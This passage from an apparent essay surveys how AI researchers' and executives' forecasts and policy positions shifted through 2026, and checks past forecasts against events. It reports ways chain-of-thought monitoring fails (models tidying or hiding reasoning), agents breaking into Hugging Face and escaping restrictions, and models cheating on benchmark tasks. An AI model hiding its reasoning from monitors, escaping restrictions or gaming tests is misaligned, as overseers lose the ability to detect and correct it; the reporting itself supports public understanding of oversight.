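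Ege Erdil is harder to classify, because he has shortened his forecast while keeping his side of the argument. In a 2025 podcast episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which required simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more powerful engines. They argued that very intelligent AI systems would likewise be only one of many changes needed to transform the economy. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The episode's title probably simplified his earlier view, but the new date is much closer than 30 years.

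Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 only about a 20% chance, but he still expects AI to improve quickly. He told Patel he expected that by the end of 2027 AI would beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In 2025 he was running a start-up that aimed to automate work, and he now works at Google DeepMind, so not everyone who joins a frontier company expects a sudden takeoff.

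### What different kinds of evidence changed

Comparing forecasts, risk estimates and policy separately makes the pattern clearer.

| Person | Expected date | View of the danger | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Much earlier from 2023 | Public estimate still about 10% | From declining to back a pause to supporting a ban on superintelligence |
| Bengio | Much earlier from 2023 | More worried from 2023 | Pause in 2023; told staff to leave in 2026 |
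| Kokotajlo | Later in 2025, earlier in 2026 | Still expects loss of control without a slowdown | Considers a pause more urgent |
| Christiano | Much earlier by 2026 | Much higher risk in the next year | From rules for companies to a pause |
| Patel | Much earlier in 2026 | No stated change | No stated change |
| Erdil | Somewhat earlier in 2026 | Less worried than Kokotajlo | Thinks it too early to pause |
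| LeCun | No clear change | Still rejects fears of takeover | Still opposes a slowdown |
| Ng | No clear change | Still rejects fears of extinction | Opposed the 2023 pause |

Observed capabilities had their clearest effect on researchers' timelines, which moved in both directions. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo expected slower progress after a disappointing 2025, and Kokotajlo reversed himself when models improved faster than he had predicted. Someone who only wanted to raise an alarm would have had little reason to publish the revision toward slower progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a contest to predict AI progress during 2025, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

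Risk estimates are harder to interpret because expecting superintelligence sooner automatically raises the estimated risk for the next year. Suppose someone always believes that superintelligence, if it arrives, has a 30% chance of taking over. If they raise their estimate of the chance that it arrives within a year from 5% to 33%, their estimate of the chance of a takeover that year rises from 1.5% to about 10%, even though they think the technology is no more dangerous than before.

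Christiano's figures fit this pattern fairly well. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Given a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, that implies a risk of about 30% if it arrives, not far above the 22% chance of an AI takeover he gave in 2023. He thinks the risk is significantly higher than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down, so his opinion of the technology may have worsened too. But most of the change in his near-term warning could come just from expecting superintelligence sooner.

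Evidence of AI's capabilities changed views on policy mainly among people who already thought powerful AI might be uncontrollable. In October 2023 Christiano wrote that a lasting, enforced global pause would greatly reduce the risk if the world were united behind it. Since it wasn't, he defended company policies that tied further development to safety measures. Three years later, expecting powerful AI much sooner, he wanted a pause. Erdil also came to expect powerful AI sooner, but he remained against pausing now because he still doubted that progress would suddenly explode.

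The incidents seem to have influenced policy and public statements more than timelines. Coxon mentioned them when he discussed danger and the prospects for an agreement, but didn't use them to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. LeCun blamed the incidents on badly designed test environments. An agent may escape its restrictions because it is capable, because its aims are wrong or because its developers were careless, and a researcher's earlier view affects which explanation seems most important.

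Arguments mattered when they gave people a reason to connect what they saw with what would happen next, as with Hinton's comparison of computers and brains or Patel's comparison of mathematics and AI research. Colleagues' opinions lowered Hinton's public risk estimate and contributed slightly to Kokotajlo's revision in April. Häggström (2026) says in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano's interview gave him another reason to shorten his own timeline.

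The number of people who changed their minds is misleading because some of them, reasonably, relied on well-informed colleagues. METR's work at Anthropic influenced both Patel and the AI Futures Project, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's November predictions as another prominent reaction to it. Häggström then changed his forecast partly because of Christiano. Counting these as four independent judgments would count some of the same evidence several times. If METR misjudged the acceleration, several of these forecasts would have to change.

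### Why published changes of mind are a poor sample

Journalists have more reason to report a resignation or a reversal than a researcher whose views have barely changed in a year. According to Mills, Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Among the replies that Zeteo collected, Hubinger's statement of a risk above 10% had about 40 million views. A reply by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who called the pace terrifying but said he didn't know the probability of literal extinction, had about half a million. The three had different followings before they posted, so the comparison is rough, but news readers were much more likely to see the definite warning than the uncertain one.

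Researchers also differ in how they can express a change of mind. Someone who becomes frightened can resign and explain why, while someone who becomes less frightened may stay in their job or join a frontier company without saying that risk played any part in the decision. Current staff may keep quiet for fear of harming their employer. Public figures who have argued one side for years may also be embarrassed to admit doubt, and LeCun and Ng both have companies or investments that depend partly on their judgment of AI.

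The resignations and essays of 2026 give little sign of how many people became less impressed with AI's prospects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, almost three people became markedly less impressed between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 for every four who became markedly more impressed. Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 may since have made the split much less even.

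## What company leaders have said and what their companies have done

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have warned about AI since 2023 while their companies have kept building stronger models. They have far more control over the pace of AI than most researchers who answer surveys or sign letters. Their testimony, essays, company policies and releases are also on record, with dates.

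### From testimony in 2023 to Davos in 2026

Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4. He proposed a government agency that would license the most capable models, along with safety standards and independent audits. When senators raised the pause letter, he said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. But he wanted models to have to pass safety tests instead of the six-month pause the letter asked for, and he wasn't sure what anyone would do once such a pause ended.

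In July 2023, Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. He asked for new models to be tested and audited, but did not ask for slower progress. In October 2023, Hassabis told *The Guardian* that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and suggested an international body modelled on the UN's climate panel.

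Anthropic went further than the others by tying its pace to safety. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as the first of its kind. In the original version, the company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle.

Altman later became less keen on regulation. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

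Amodei and Hassabis discussed the pace of AI progress at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Hassabis said it would be good if progress were somewhat slower than he expected, because society needed time to adapt, but that slowing down would require coordination. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. He thought the two of them could reach an agreement if their companies were the only ones competing, but that an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach.

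That month Amodei also published *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He already wished for more time, but at that point he still called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable, because other companies or authoritarian states would carry on.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause AI development unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. According to TIME, the new policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

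### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026 (Pachocki, 2026). He describes AI as a technology that its makers grow more than they design. He recalls a night in 2023 when he and a colleague saw the first results that convinced them reasoning models would scale. They spent the night trying to absorb the idea that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. He now expects progress to continue to the point of recursive self-improvement.

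Much of his worry concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is OpenAI's main way of noticing that a model has bad intentions. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes him as saying that its reliability is "progressively diminishing". One reason is that models now mix their reasoning with conversation. OpenAI has to supervise the conversation, so training can teach a model to tidy up the reasoning that monitors need to see. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and stronger models can work out more without writing anything down.

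He is no more confident about the methods for training a model to behave well. A Chinese account of the essay, 新智元's *RSI真的来了！* (2026), explains the weaknesses of two. Rewarding good behaviour works in situations that resemble the training but can fail in new ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face followed a rule against tricking people but ignored most others. Developers can instead rely on the idea of good conduct that a model absorbs from human writing, but a model under heavy pressure to solve a hard problem may find reasons to abandon its principles.

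Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises Pachocki as willing to hold back further scaling unilaterally when necessary, but believing that OpenAI cannot solve the problem alone. As an example of restraint, Pachocki said he believed a little more computing power would bring another jump in mathematical ability, but that OpenAI chose to keep it for automated alignment research. Outsiders can't easily check how much the company gave up.

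By contrast, OpenAI's other announcement that day was that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). Pachocki's plan also relies on automated researchers to help with alignment, so the automation that brings self-improvement closer is part of how he plans to deal with it.

In November he proposed using perplexity to measure how far models had advanced. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of a text. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, its loss is the average of −log p over many tokens, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly between eight tokens, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. *OpenAI Shares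 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing OpenAI's figures helps competitors, but that the need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would also account for better algorithms. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes points out this advantage but isn't sure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, and the figure would not reflect abilities that a model gained later through reinforcement learning. The proposal appeared just after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on the acceleration of AI research. These had frightened many people in the industry, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*.

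### Amodei's plan, step by step

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, six days after Pachocki's essay. He wanted slower progress, citing AI's growing role in building better AI and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

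Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In his view, the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about dangerous systems by studying them. Altman made a similar objection in 2023, that nobody knew how to use the time. Amodei believes researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, because current models misbehave in ways worth studying.

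His plan has three steps, though the second requires action by both companies and governments.

| Part of the plan | What it involves | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with ongoing, employee-like access check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic, by its own promise; other companies if they agree or the law requires it | Evaluators at work in Anthropic; OpenAI has promised to match it |
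| Coordination among companies | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Rival companies | No shared speed limit |
| Government action in democracies | Legal permission to coordinate, and rules for every frontier company | Lawmakers and regulators | No federal law in the United States |
| Talks with authoritarian states | Limits that each side can verify, as far as possible | National governments | An incident hotline between the United States and China |

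Only the first part applied to Anthropic immediately. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". But no law requires the company to take this step, and it could withdraw the promise as it withdrew its pause commitment in February.

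AI companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Amodei therefore wants an antitrust waiver from the American government, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Talks with China would be harder still. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an expert thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be more difficult than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

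### Who agreed and who objected

Altman replied in a post the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*), and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that a greater focus on safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile. Ingham (2026) reports in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* that OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public until 2027.

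Hassabis, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh. But agreeing on a limit is harder than agreeing that the frontier needs pacing. In October Altman described to his staff three proposals that companies had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to choose one, let alone persuade its rivals to adopt it.

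Parekh (2026) recounts in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with Dario Amodei. In June 2025 Huang had already said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that the safe way to develop it was in the open. Huang has a financial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train models and Amodei wants tighter controls on selling them to China.

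Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had set out a different objection in an August essay. Parekh's *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (2026) compares fourteen statements from American and Chinese sources and finds that most of the American leaders and scientists fear losing control of AI, while Zuckerberg fears that a few people will control it. He wants to give billions of people their own superintelligence and to resume releasing open models. A slowdown run by a few companies and a government would worsen the problem he describes. LeCun, the other American exception in the comparison, considers the warnings harmful.

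President Trump's administration had long described AI as a race with China that the United States had to win. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the future. In its AI Action Plan, published that July under the title *Winning the Race*, the administration promised to remove rules that held back American companies. On this view, an American slowdown would let China catch up. According to Parekh, the US government called the alarm a hoax after Amodei's September essay.

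The administration's actions have been less consistent than its argument against a slowdown, and officials were evidently willing to accept some outside checks. In June 2026 the administration suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. By late November Amodei could also cite the hotline with China and a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

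Some Chinese commentators see the proposal as a threat to China. In *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"), published on the technology site Huxiu, 底线思维 (2026) argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that international standards and outside audits would turn America's lead into law. The commentary also sees a contradiction in Pachocki's essay. He says defence against other people's AI is the best reason to keep training stronger models quickly, but he also wants everyone to slow down. OpenAI can do only the first of these by itself.

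Washington and Huxiu raise nearly the same objection, since each suspects that a slowdown would help the other side. The objection is weaker against Amodei's third step, in which the two countries would accept limits together, but that step is also the furthest from happening.

### The leaked bill and the November measures

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Six weeks later Amodei published the second part of his essay, which set out five principles for a law. These were stricter than the bill on the points critics had attacked.

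| | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators without a licence | The government or licensed outside testers |
| Power to block a model | Only if the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Power to block both release and internal training |
| State laws | Federal law overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

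The backlash may have changed Anthropic's position, or Amodei may always have wanted more than his company thought Congress would pass. The next draft Anthropic gives lawmakers will be better evidence than the essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei about state laws and keeping companies liable for the harm they cause.

The most unusual principle would make a company that trained a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a regulator could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent AI from building its own successor before people understand it. The other principles would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments when training or internal use begins, and thresholds beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had kept up.

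This time Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. It postponed training its next model from November until at least January, and Amodei warned that the delay could last longer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said no incident had caused the delay. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 staff from capabilities to alignment, security and related work. For 14 days after training a frontier model, it will use the model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic can end them.

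Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one day's price is weak evidence of what a delay will cost.

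The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a system nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants written into law, would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he hopes to gain. Both totals are probably too high, because researchers could keep making progress with older models during each wait.

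### Releases, computing power and outside access

All three companies kept releasing stronger models after their leaders endorsed pacing, although Anthropic paused its general releases at the end of November. The Decoder noted that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, in the same week that Amodei published an essay complaining that governments were moving too slowly. Customers were already using Fable 5.1 when his September essay appeared. In *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, Vonk (2026) used Fable 5.1 to help write about the September essay, and compared Amodei to a baker warning people about his own bread. Fable 5.2 followed in November, about three weeks before Anthropic announced the pause.

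OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. By early September 2026 it had reached GPT-6 Astra, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra. On 18 November, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

These releases don't directly contradict what the leaders said. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and a company can release many small improvements while capabilities grow slowly, or release nothing while they grow quickly in private. But METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so in this case frequent releases did accompany faster progress. By November, the public had more evidence that progress was speeding up than that it was slowing down.

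Computing power has also kept growing. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, but nothing suggests that companies slowed it for safety. The data cover the whole industry and end in mid-2026, before Amodei's and Pachocki's essays. None of the voluntary measures that Parekh lists from Amodei's November essay limits how many chips Anthropic buys. Anthropic's next training run could therefore start later but use more hardware, a small version of the overhang that opponents of a pause describe.

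Anthropic has most clearly kept its promise on evaluators. METR had already spent three months inside the company, and by late November Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report and tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. People who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view, a problem Amodei said evaluators should solve.

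### Whether stopping alone would help

The companies explain the gap between their warnings and their conduct by pointing to their rivals. If a careful company stops, they say, less careful ones will take the lead, and the careful company will lose the money for safety research and its influence over everyone else. Anthropic used this reasoning when it dropped its pause commitment. In November Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

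He adds that a leading company can improve its rivals' behaviour, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. By the Paris summit in early 2025, more than 16 companies had committed to safety plans, although governments had also pressed them to do so.

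Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence, meant to let it lead on safety, also encourages its rivals to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also admits that his strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues from this that Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

Häggström goes further in thinking that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He supports what advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued against it in November. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published replies.

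If Amodei is right that American companies are only a few months apart, one company's decision to stop would by itself delay the most advanced AI by a few months at most. The case for stopping alone therefore depends on its political effect, such as whether seeing a leading company give up its business would persuade governments to restrain the others. No leading company has tried this. Anthropic's six-week delay is the closest test so far, but OpenAI responded with renewed calls for guardrails (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), not a delay of its own.

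## Past forecasts checked against what happened

Researchers and executives argue for a faster or slower pace partly by predicting what AI will soon do, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Most forecasters since 2022 have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and software. Some have also overestimated AI, especially in predicting how soon it would change work or alarm the public.

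### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast unless it names a checkable event and a date. If it also gives a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

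In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. One question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, where 0 is the best possible score and 1 the worst. Experts had given it 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. If AI had not reached that standard, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

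Both groups missed badly, but one result is weak evidence about a forecaster, because events with a 2.3% chance do happen about once in 43 times. A fair test needs a list of forecasts written down before the outcomes were known. Otherwise a critic can make anyone look foolish by choosing only their misses. Sceptics often cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Enthusiasts can cite the Olympiad in reply, but neither example shows how often either side is right.

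The institute has checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On those 38, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". On AI, participants underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). On average, experts had given the scores that models achieved about a 30% chance, and superforecasters about 12%. A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50%, guessing too low about as often as too high, so experts were somewhat too cautious about these tests and superforecasters much too cautious.

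The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They therefore underestimated AI progress without underestimating technology in general. The institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results can't show whose fears about extinction are most reasonable.

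### The milestones that published researchers dated in 2023

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers estimated when AI could do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once a leading lab could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not the lab wanted to. Grace and colleagues published the year in which the combined forecast for each task reached 50%, but no probabilities for 2026. The forecasts therefore can't be given Brier scores, though the years can still be compared with events.

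| Task | Year of 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model without help | By 2028 | Done |
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Done |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | By 2033 | Done in 2025 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | By 2033 | Done in 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | By 2033 | Apparently not yet |
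| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not yet |
| Study a given question in machine learning and write a paper fit for a leading conference | 2042 | Done or close |
| Routinely think up and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Proofs done, choice of theorems unclear |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 | Done in September 2026 |

The last task was completed 24 years earlier than forecast. The survey had described it as choosing a problem from a list of famous unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solving it "without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. On 1 September 2026, when six remained unsolved, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*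 (2026) reports that up to 10,000 copies of the model worked at once and solved one.

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the proof shows smooth motion can break down in a finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. A computer checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can verify. A strict judge might still quibble with "without more input", because OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI also couldn't rule out that anonymised data from two mathematicians working on related problems had helped improve its models.

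The theorem-proving task is harder to judge. On 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. But the survey task also required AI to come up with the theorems, and proving other people's conjectures doesn't show that it can.

A table like this makes the respondents look more pessimistic than they were, because in 2026 it can show which tasks came early but not whether tasks forecast for 2033 or 2040 will come late. The laundry and wiring tasks may come later than forecast. In the five and a half years after AI Impacts' 2016 survey, AI advanced faster than respondents expected in text and code but more slowly in game playing and robotics. Even so, a few late robotics tasks wouldn't offset an error of 24 years.

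### Forecasts about Millennium problems

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, answered a similar question in 2025, before AI had solved any of the problems. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one, as quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The September proof settled all three forecasts, with Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, but they amount to one miss because they depend on the same event. Experts also disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%.

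Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also expected a longer wait. The median answer to *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, although only 17 people had taken part. That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so slow refereeing could make a forecaster's date wrong even if they were right about AI's ability. The median forecast for the next solution by either a human or a machine was September 2031.

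A low forecast can also be right. On the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), the community gave AI a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025. None came, and the forecast earned an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several proof-checking programs.

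Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2026. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the central Metaculus estimate had been 2035 only days earlier, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before that. In July the Metaculus date had still been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many Metaculus users don't revise their forecasts regularly, so an up-to-date median would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, though he doubts it would have been close to 2026. Claude also gave a low estimate, 0.05%, when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

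The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better test than most surprising results because people had named that problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign. In 2024, for example, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it. With earlier results, as Yudkowsky pointed out, one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

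But the result doesn't show that everyone who doubted AI's ability earlier in the year was wrong. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* correctly reported that Claude had only made progress on a related question. The hypothesis was one of six problems that OpenAI's agents attempted in September, and they failed to solve it. Alpöge chose which two ideas to combine in the successful approach, so the result wouldn't meet AI Impacts' condition that people give no further input. He did write, however, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

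Like Patel, Häggström compares mathematics to AI research, and he thinks the proof matters mainly as a sign that AI could soon be good at improving itself. Within about a week, the probability on a prediction market that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls that an overreaction.

### METR's record of time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best record for checking forecasts about software. METR reports them at success rates of 50% and 80%, and the two figures are too different for a forecast of one to be checked against the other.

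| When METR had published the figures | Longest 50% horizon | Longest 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 1 hour | About 15 minutes |
| End of 2025 | About 5 hours | About half an hour |
| April 2026 | About 12 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 May 2026 | — | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| November 2026, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours | — |

In March 2025 METR estimated that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the actual figure. METR has since found faster growth. In January 2026 it cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026), and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

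People who expected a sudden jump in 2025 were also wrong. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in August 2025, compared with eight hours in the very fast scenario that Greenblatt had taken seriously. The first model to pass eight hours was Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about six months later than in the scenario. That error is large for a one-year forecast but small compared with the errors in the AI Impacts survey's dates.

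Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. In March she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her January forecast, though METR was using different tasks by then. She may have judged her forecast a failure too soon.

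The LEAP panel's forecast for the 80% horizon looked too low even sooner. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. If the horizon kept doubling every four months after May, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2026.

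These measurements have become much less precise as models have improved. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had estimated, rather than measured, how long people would take on many of them. METR first announced 14.5 hours for that model and later corrected a modelling error. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. Models also cheat on some tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The rise from one hour to more than a day is far too large for these problems to explain, but an apparent miss of a few hours in a forecast for 2026 may only reflect measurement error.

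### The AI Digest exercise for 2025

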